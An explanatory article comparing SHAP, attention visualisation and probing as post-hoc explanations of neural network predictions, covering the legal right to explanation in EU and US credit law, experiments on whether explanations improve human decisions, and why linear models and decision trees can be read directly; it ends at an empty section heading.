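# Post-hoc explanation of neural network predictions: SHAP, attention visualisation and probing compared

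## Neural network predictions and the idea of explaining them afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate procedure produces after training. People want such explanations mostly for neural networks, because a network gives an answer (this applicant will default, this film review is negative) without a reason, and inspecting its internals reveals only a very large set of numbers. Three of the most widely used methods are SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs; attention visualisation, which displays how a network weights the positions in a text when it combines information from them; and probing, which tests what information a second, much smaller model can extract from the network's internal states.

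### How a network turns features into a prediction

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its inputs are called features, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel or a word in a sentence. During training, a program runs the model on many examples with known answers and changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The weights then stay fixed, and the model computes a prediction for any new input by arithmetic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". People choose the examples, the general shape of the function and the rule for changing the weights, but training determines the weights themselves.

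A neural network is made up of layers, and each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The results are the layer's activations, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The last layer produces the prediction, which in a classifier is usually one probability for each class.

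A toy lending model shows why a neural network's weights are hard to interpret. It has two features, income and debt, and one layer of two units between the features and the output. The first unit computes income minus twice the debt, and the second computes three times the debt minus income. Both replace negative results with zero. The approval score is twice the first unit's output, minus the second unit's output. An applicant with income 4 and debt 1 gets unit outputs of 2 and 0 and a score of 4. Raising income to 5 would raise the score to 6, a gain of 2 points. An applicant with income 4 and debt 3 gets unit outputs of 0 and 5 and a score of −5. Raising income to 5 would raise that score to −4, a gain of only 1 point. None of the model's six weights is "the effect of income", because that effect depends on the applicant's debt.

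A person can work through six weights by hand, but a neural network can have millions. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) studied a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Its final layer alone has about four million weights, which connect 4,096 activations to 1,000 class scores. They compared this network with a linear score, in which each pixel has a single weight and the size of the weight gives the pixel's importance. The network's weights can't be read this way because its score is a highly non-linear function of the image. Printing all the weights would give a complete explanation, but nobody could use it. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, still count "simply print all weights" as an explanation of the whole model, at what is arguably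 the lowest possible level of abstraction.

The activations are not much easier to read than the weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that no layer can add information about the input, because each works only with the previous layer's output. The layers differ in how easy the information is to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the raw code of an image file. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the danger in time. Training pushes a network towards activations that its last layer can use easily, but nothing in the process makes them easy for people to use. Researchers have found single neurons with a clear role, such as tracking quotation marks or brackets in a text, but Barez and colleagues report that many others respond strongly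 to several concepts with no evident connection.

Researchers have long struggled to explain how neural networks work, even as the networks have become much more capable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was no clear understanding of why large image networks perform so well. Thirteen years later, Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

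*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network starts with a list of numbers for each token, and a stack of layers revises these lists. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes two parts in each layer of the encoder, the half of the original design that reads the input. The attention part moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the list at each position separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in the original model. For every position, a head computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and determine how much each position contributes to the update. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore has 400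 attention weights per head, or 3,200 in one eight-head layer. The network computes these weights anew for each input, unlike the weights set in training, which are the same for every input.

### Explanations from outside the model

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can follow their computation. These models are called inherently interpretable, or "intrinsically" interpretable in much of the literature. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives linear models and decision trees as the standard examples. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They say that a complex model is too hard to understand to be its own explanation, so explaining it requires a simpler model that approximates it.

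The main weakness of post-hoc explanation is that it only approximates the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) states that a post-hoc explanation is an output of the explanation method and may fail to reflect what the model did. Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, even though the model hasn't changed. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes the model, and this must be tested separately.

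Post-hoc methods nevertheless have two practical advantages, both noted by Madsen and colleagues. They do not change the model, so they cannot reduce its accuracy, and people can apply them to a system already in use, for instance when a mistake has caused harm and someone has to account for it. Madsen and colleagues also take seriously the objection that it may be unreasonable to expect an explanation from a model that nobody designed to be explained. They answer that interpretable designs depend heavily on the task and that industry rarely builds them. That answer explains why post-hoc methods are popular, but it gives no reason to believe any particular explanation. Madsen and colleagues warn that the claim that a model is interpretable by design also has to be verified.

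Attention does not fit neatly into the division between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) lists attention-based methods among the post-hoc families, while Madsen and colleagues treat attention as intrinsic because it is part of the architecture. Both classifications have some merit. The network computes the attention weights while making its prediction, but a person looking at a chart of the weights after training adds the interpretation that a large weight marks an important word. This interpretation makes attention visualisation a post-hoc explanation, and it is also the part most open to doubt.

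Explanations can also be local, accounting for one prediction, or global, accounting for the model's behaviour over all inputs. In the toy lending model, "one more unit of income adds 2 points" is a correct local explanation for the first applicant but wrong for the second. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that features that are important overall may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa. To give users a global picture, they show a small selection of representative local explanations. According to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, work on language tends to favour local explanations because individual predictions are easier to inspect.

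Methods also differ in the access they require. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) separates model-agnostic methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, from model-specific ones, which typically use its gradients, activations or weights. (A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly.) The general form of SHAP is model-agnostic, although Lundberg and Lee also describe faster versions that exploit the structure of particular models. Attention visualisation requires attention weights, so it applies only to networks that have them. A probe requires activations and examples labelled for the property in question. A bank that rents a model over the internet and receives only its outputs can therefore compute SHAP values, but it cannot draw attention charts or train probes.

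### The question behind each method

Madsen and colleagues illustrate their survey with fragments of film reviews, one of which reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The correct label is negative, but the example model gives that label a probability of only 0.18. Someone responsible for the model might want to know why it got this one wrong.

SHAP shows which inputs moved a particular output away from a baseline. Lundberg and Lee define the baseline as the output one would expect without knowing any of the features, and SHAP values account for the difference between that baseline and the actual output. For the film review, SHAP would give five numbers, one per word. They might show that "handsome" pushed the model strongly towards "positive" and that "unfulfilling" pushed back too weakly to offset it. This type of explanation is called a feature attribution.

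Attention visualisation shows how the network weighted the positions in its input. If each word of the five-word example is one token, every attention head produces a five-by-five grid, in which each row shows how one position divided its attention among the five. The row for "drama" may show that its update drew mostly on "unfulfilling". Since the entries are shares and never negative, the grid does not show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

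Probing instead tests whether a chosen property can be read from the activations of a given layer. Alain and Bengio phrase this as whether a part of the model contains any information about some factor, which the researcher chooses. For the review, the factor could be the presence of a contrast, which the word "but" signals here, or the grammatical class of each word. They compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which take readings without affecting the model. However, the prediction may have nothing to do with the property the researcher chose.

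Probing is also hard to compare with the other two methods because SHAP values and attention weights exist for each input separately. Researchers normally train a probe on the activations from many examples and then judge it by its error on other examples from the same dataset, as Alain and Bengio did with images. The result describes a layer and a dataset, for example "a simple classifier can usually tell from layer 6 whether a phrase contains a contrast", so Madsen and colleagues class probes for linguistic information as global explanations. Researchers can also run the trained probe on the activations for the one review, but the reason to trust its output is its accuracy on the dataset, and even a correct output shows only that the activations contained the information. The network may not have used that information when it computed 0.18. It is therefore an open question whether probing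 explains individual predictions at all, whereas SHAP does explain them, even if its explanations have faults.

### A short history

Feature attribution for deep networks developed in image recognition. Simonyan and colleagues computed how strongly a class score would respond to a small change in each pixel of a photograph and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. They credit a similar technique to 2010 work on Bayesian classification. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of one input, for instance with some of the words deleted. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original, and presents its coefficients as the explanation. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and five other methods share one linear form, and proposed SHAP as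 the only member of this class with three properties they considered desirable. Attention heat maps came from machine translation. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio plotted the attention weights of an English-to-French network as a grid and took the bright cells to show which English words mattered for each French one. For "European Economic Area", the bright cells ran in reverse, matching the French word order. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) included similar plots for translation into German, with less sharp patterns. With transformers, researchers had many more attention heads to plot, and by 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, they were openly disputing whether attention explains anything. The same survey reports that probing flourished from 2016 to 2019. *Probing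 Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites an early example from 2016, in which Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik used simple classification tasks to look for evidence that networks combine the meanings of words. Others tested whether a classifier could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer's activations, and together they produced a large catalogue of what networks contain.

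## What people need an explanation of a single prediction for

People who ask why a model made a prediction usually have a decision to make, such as whether to appeal, what to change before applying again, or whether to trust the output. An explanation that works well for one decision can be useless for another because they require different information. Six purposes recur in law, medicine and research. The table lists the question behind each purpose and what would answer it when a model has turned down a loan application.

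| Purpose | Question | What would answer it for a refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Contesting the decision | Did it rest on correct data and proper grounds? | The data the bank held and the criteria it applied |
| Recourse | What change would alter the outcome? | The nearest figures that the model would approve |
| Finding errors | Did the model use a shortcut that will fail elsewhere? | Tests on cases where the shortcut is absent |
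| Relying on the output | Is this output likely to be right? | The model's error rate on similar applicants |
| Learning about the world | Does the model's pattern hold outside the model? | Evidence on what makes people repay |
| Overseeing the system | Does it behave acceptably over all its cases? | Approval and error rates across groups of applicants |

Finding errors matters because a network can be accurate for the wrong reason. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from American hospitals. About 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, so a network could score well by recognising the hospital. The researchers found that networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians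 place in the corner of an image. Performance dropped on X-rays from a third hospital system. A doctor at the first hospital who saw only correct predictions would have had no reason to suspect that the network might be relying on such cues.

Scientists may care less about the model than about the patterns it has learned. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. Feature attributions singled out three of the geometric properties, and the mathematicians on the team used this hint to formulate a conjecture, which they then corrected and proved.

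### One refused loan, several answers

The toy lending model is enough to show that the answers differ. If the bank approves any score of 0 or more, it refuses the applicant with income 4 and debt 3, who scores −5.

If she asks for the reason, the answer depends on whom the bank compares her with. One approved applicant has income 4 and debt 1, and scores 4. She has the same income as this applicant, so debt accounts for the whole 9-point difference. Another approved applicant has income 7 and debt 3, which gives unit outputs of 1 and 2 and a score of 0. She has the same debt as this applicant, so income accounts for the whole 5-point difference. So "your debt was too high" and "your income was too low" are both correct answers.

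She could change the bank's decision by raising her income to 7 or cutting her debt to about 1.7. If the bank gave only the first reason, debt, its explanation would be true but would omit the option of raising her income. It also wouldn't tell her how much debt to pay off. The gap between the reasons given and what she needs to know is wider in large models. Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar attributions can do no better than guessing at some questions of this kind.

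Now suppose the bank has counted a loan she has already repaid, and her true debt is 1. Her correct score is 4, and the bank should have approved her. Neither the reason nor the advice reveals the mistake. To contest the refusal, she needs to see the debt figure the bank entered. That figure is part of the input, so the bank can show it to her without using an explanation method.

A loan officer who can overrule the model needs to know how far to trust its forecast. The arithmetic behind −5 may be correct and the forecast still wrong, because the model may predict poorly for people like the applicant. Explaining how the model reached the score does not show how often the model is wrong. The score also does not show what makes people repay. If the applicant cleared part of her recorded debt with a private loan from her brother, the model would approve her, although her chance of repaying the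 bank might not have improved. A supervisor who wants to know whether the bank treats groups of applicants fairly cannot learn that from an explanation of one refusal.

### What the law requires

In the leading European Union case, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score, but the score suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand. CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is fully automated.

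An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also asked for a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", however complex, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Disclosing a complex formula or describing every step in detail does not satisfy Article 15(1)(h), because neither is concise and intelligible.

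The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a post-hoc explanation that is easy to follow but misdescribes the model, so a company that relies on an approximation takes a legal risk if the approximation is poor. The judgment does not cover approximations or how to measure their accuracy.

As one example, the Court suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats this suggestion. Such an explanation answers the recourse question, but the Court had said that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view and contest the decision. It serves both purposes when the disputed data are wrong, since CK could then see whether the error mattered. It helps less when she objects to the criteria themselves. If she learned that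 a different address would have changed her score, she would know that address counted, but not why the company thought it fair to use it.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian provision that excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a business secret.

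The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It reaches further than the GDPR in one respect, because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if a human signs off on them. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's trade association, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

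Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, therefore predicts that it will remain secondary to the GDPR. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

Article 86 formally applies already, but it is less clear when people can use it. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit assessment. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article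 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026.

In practice, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act depends on rules that have been postponed. These include the test for which systems are high-risk and the duty in Article 26(11) to inform people about the use of such a system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records a grace period for that duty. A person could therefore have a right to an explanation before anyone has to tell them that a high-risk system was used. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, a bank could keep an existing credit model outside Article 86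 for years. Courts have not yet settled how these provisions fit together, and until they do, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a firmer basis for seeking an explanation.

American law has more specific rules about credit but fewer about algorithms. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant she can request them. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that a lender cannot escape this duty by using an algorithm too complex to understand. The circular is only guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

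Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons for refusing credit must accurately describe factors it actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It describes two acceptable ways to select them. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods that produce substantially similar results are also acceptable.

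These two comparisons can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as the two approved applicants did in the toy example, and the regulation lets the lender choose between them. Both comparisons also require a scorecard that assigns points to each factor. A neural network has no such points, so a lender using one must first calculate how much each factor contributed to the result, for example with SHAP. None of the GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B requires SHAP or any other particular technique.

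### Whether explanations improve decisions

The law gives explanations to people affected by a decision, but developers more often offer them to the people making it, on the theory that a doctor or loan officer who sees the model's reasons will follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to see predictions with or without explanations. Both groups should see the predictions because an accurate model can improve decisions without any explanation.

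Early experiments often used a model much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it more often raised their accuracy, even if they agreed without thinking. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing models about as accurate as people. Crowd workers either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The model was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations, such as highlighted words. Working with the model improved accuracy on some tasks, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

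Crowd workers have little at stake and no special training, so a study of clinicians is a harder test. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a model's predictions either alone or with heat maps of the X-ray regions that had influenced those predictions. Each participant saw predictions from both a standard model and versions that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

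Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points on their own and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval includes both a useful benefit and some harm, so the study does not prove that the explanations had no effect. It does show that they fell far short of protecting clinicians from a bad model, which is when readers most need them.

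*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference. The finding about explanations comes from comparing experiments that differ in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one experiment. The search ended in June 2023, so the meta-analysis does not cover work with today's language models.

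Later experiments suggest that explanations can affect people very differently even when their average effect is near zero. Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's predictions, and 14.3 days with both predictions and explanations. The further improvement with explanations was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without them. The study was too small to establish who benefits.

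Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, tested SHAP with 63 surgeons and physicians who were deciding on blood products for surgical patients. They measured acceptance as how far clinicians moved from their first answer towards the system's recommendation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Average acceptance was 0.50 with the recommendation alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 when a written clinical explanation accompanied the chart. Greater acceptance is an improvement only when the recommendation is right, and Bansal and colleagues had already found that explanations can raise acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations.

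There is also good evidence that explanations can improve people's performance. Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave factory workers and radiologists either a model's prediction alone or the same prediction with a heat map. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) among factory workers looking for defects in electronic products, and by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3) among radiologists looking for lung lesions. Both comparisons are with people who saw the prediction alone, so the model's accuracy cannot account for the gains.

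One plausible reason for the difference from the JAMA study is that a heat map makes some predictions easier to check than others. A defect or a lesion has a location, so an expert who is shown the place can look there and check it. Heart failure and pneumonia can affect large, overlapping areas of an X-ray, so a doctor cannot tell from a bright patch over the lungs which disease caused the shadow. More generally, Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help people outperform the model only to the extent that they make its answer easier to verify.

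*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes five experiments in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce blind acceptance of the model's answers, because checking took little effort anyway. On hard mazes they did, provided that checking the explanation took less work than solving the maze. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so they may not read a long or difficult explanation when they need it.

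The order in which people receive information can matter as much as its content. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 participants use a model's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some designs made participants think first, for instance by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the designs less. A company that chooses its explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore pick a design that leaves customers more likely to accept wrong advice.

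*The effect of medical explanations from large language models* (Spitzer et al., 2025) compared 2,020 assessments by radiologists who received no help, a language model's diagnosis, a list of alternative diagnoses, or a diagnosis with written step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was 12.2% higher with the diagnosis and reasoning than with no help, and adding the reasoning to the diagnosis raised it by 7.2%. A radiologist can check each step against the image and her own knowledge, even if the text does not describe how the network arrived at its answer. An explanation that is unfaithful to the model can therefore still improve her decision, but it is of doubtful value to anyone auditing the system.

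Explanations can also help people who are looking for errors in the model itself. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no control group, so a second look alone might have made some students more suspicious.

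Snow is also easy to recognise as a bad reason for a prediction. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained models to depend on shortcuts they had planted, then tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations mostly failed to do so, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Some feature attributions also pointed to a shortcut in models that did not use it.

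## Why linear models and decision trees can be read directly

Someone who suspects that a small linear model or decision tree relies on a shortcut can look for it directly, because every feature the model uses appears in its equation or its branches. With a neural network, she has to use explanations that may miss the shortcut. Linear models and decision trees have long been considered interpretable, and in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave decision trees an "A+" for interpretability. Whether these models deserve their reputation depends on what "interpretable" means and on how large the model is.

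### Three senses of "interpretable"

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the word, and he distinguished three possible meanings. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation needed for the prediction in a reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning people can understand, such as a branch for patients whose blood pressure is above 150. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand its training procedure well enough to know how that procedure will behave on new data, for example because they can prove that it always reaches a single solution.

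A model can have one of these properties without the others. The toy lending network has only six weights, so anyone can simulate it with pencil and paper, but one of its units computes "income minus twice the debt", which has no obvious meaning in banking. A decision tree with ten levels can have 1,024 endpoints, too many to take in at once, yet each prediction takes only ten comparisons. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. Algorithmic transparency is useful to an engineer who has to retrain a model on new data, but a refused applicant learns nothing about her own case from it.

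Lipton denies that linear models and decision trees are interpretable by nature, because so much depends on their size. Researchers who compare such models have to account for size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which applies the same three senses, limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### A loan equation and a loan tree

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a linear model:

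score = 2 + 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments

The bank approves any score of 2 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and three missed payments scores 2 + 2 − 2.4 = 1.6, so the bank refuses her.

She can read the reason for the refusal, the size of each effect and the remedy from this one line of arithmetic. The bank refused her because her missed payments took away 2.4 points and her income added only 2. The coefficients, the numbers that multiply the features, show that each missed payment subtracts 0.8 points and each extra thousand of income adds 0.05. Her score is 0.4 points below the 2 she needs for a loan. One fewer missed payment would raise it to 2.4, and an income of 48 thousand would raise it to exactly 2.

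In the toy network, an extra unit of income was worth 2 points to one applicant and 1 point to another. In this equation an extra thousand adds 0.05 points for everyone, so the difference between any two applicants splits cleanly. An approved applicant with an income of 60 and one missed payment scores 4.2, which is 2.6 points more. Income accounts for 1 point of that gap and missed payments for 1.6, whichever figure one changes first. (For a linear model whose features it treats as independent, SHAP does the same subtraction with an average applicant in place of the approved one.)

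A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of conditions. Suppose the bank uses a tree with two splits. Applicants with two missed payments or fewer get a loan. For applicants with three or more, the tree splits again on income, and only those with an income of 50 or above are approved. The same applicant follows the path "three or more missed payments, income below 50", which is the reason the bank refuses her. The path also shows that one missed payment fewer or an income of 50 would change the outcome.

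Linear models and decision trees can be read directly because the computation that produces a prediction can also serve as its explanation. In a linear model, this computation is the equation with the applicant's figures filled in, and in a tree it is the path. A bank that gives the equation or the path as its explanation is therefore giving a necessarily faithful one. However, a person may not be able to follow the computation, depending on their background and the size of the model.

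Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this argument against post-hoc methods. By a black box she means a model that is secret or too complicated for people to understand. She argues that a separate explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equal to it and make the original unnecessary, so every separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. That conclusion is too strong for explanations that make only narrow claims. For example, "One more unit of income would raise this applicant's score by 1 point" was exactly true of the second applicant in the toy network, although it described very little of the network. Rudin's argument works better against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box. If the two agree on 90% of cases, a person who receives one explanation cannot tell whether her case is among the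 other 10%.

### Where direct reading breaks down

A linear model with 20,000 features, one for each word in a vocabulary, is too large for anyone to simulate as a whole. Lipton points out that a big enough linear model or tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Single predictions from the 20,000-feature model can still be easy to follow. To check its score for the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a person would only have to add up five coefficients, one for each word. They couldn't do this for a photograph, because every pixel has a value.

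Readable coefficients are also of little use if the features are obscure. An applicant can understand a coefficient of −0.8 on "missed payments" but not on "third component of account activity". Data scientists often need such elaborate features to make a linear model competitive. Lipton cites one of his studies, on clinical data, in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by giving up decomposability.

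Adding a feature can even change the sign of a coefficient. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Invented figures for 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people show how this happens. Among the older people, 800 are vaccinated, and 10% of them catch flu, against 20% of the other 200. Among the younger people, 200 are vaccinated, and 1% of them catch flu, against 2% of the other 800. The vaccinated have half the risk in both age groups, but overall 8.2% of them catch flu, against 5.6% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A linear model gives vaccination a coefficient of +2.6 percentage points when it is the only feature and −5.5 points when age is included.

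Both coefficients correctly describe what their models do, but it would be a mistake to read +2.6 as the effect of the vaccine. A coefficient gives a feature's effect on the model's output, and something else may cause the outcome in the world. Lipton cites a model, which Caruana and colleagues described in a 2015 paper, that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, but it arose because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less of the care that had kept them alive. Likewise, in the loan equation, −0.8 is the effect of a missed payment on the score and does not show how far a missed payment reduces anyone's ability to repay.

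Trees become harder to read as they grow, and forests are harder still. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, often hundreds, each trained on a different sample of the data. A person can read any one path, but no single path explains the forest's prediction, because a forest of 500 trees combines the results of 500 paths, which may use different thresholds for the same feature.

Even a small tree can give a misleading reason. Take a second applicant to the bank's tree, with three missed payments and an income of 60. The tree approves everyone with an income of 50 or above, so her income alone was enough. But her path to approval is "three or more missed payments, income of 50 or above", which reads as if the missed payments had helped. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) call a path redundant if its prediction would still be certain without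 some of its conditions. They proved that the number of unnecessary conditions can be arbitrarily large. For some functions, even a tree that cannot be made smaller without losing accuracy has a path that lists every feature when two would be enough. In the trees they trained on a wide range of public datasets, on average 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one training program and 46.9% with another.

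In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), the same three researchers found redundant paths even in trees that other programs had optimised for accuracy and small size. Their algorithms delete the unnecessary conditions in negligible time. The shortened reason is technically a post-hoc explanation, since a separate procedure produces it after training, but it is provably correct.

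That suggests comparing models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, made this comparison for models whose features and answers are all yes or no. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows at most polynomially with the model's size. "Hard" means that, on standard assumptions, no algorithm is fast in every case. The tree column covers a slightly broader class of diagrams that includes decision trees.

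| Question | Trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of changes that would alter the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these features alone guarantee the answer? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many inputs with these known features would get a yes? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

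The recourse question in the first row can be harder to answer for a network than for a linear model or a decision tree. For a linear model, a program can rank the features by how far changing each one would move the score towards the threshold, then change them in that order until the answer flips. For a tree, it can check every leaf that gives the other answer and count the changes needed to reach it. In a network, the effect of one change depends on the others, so in the worst case the program has to search through combinations of changes.

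Neither trees nor linear models are easier to analyse on every question, but neural networks are never easier than either. These results describe how hard the questions are for a computer in the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that they reflect what people find understandable.

### Whether people benefit from a readable model

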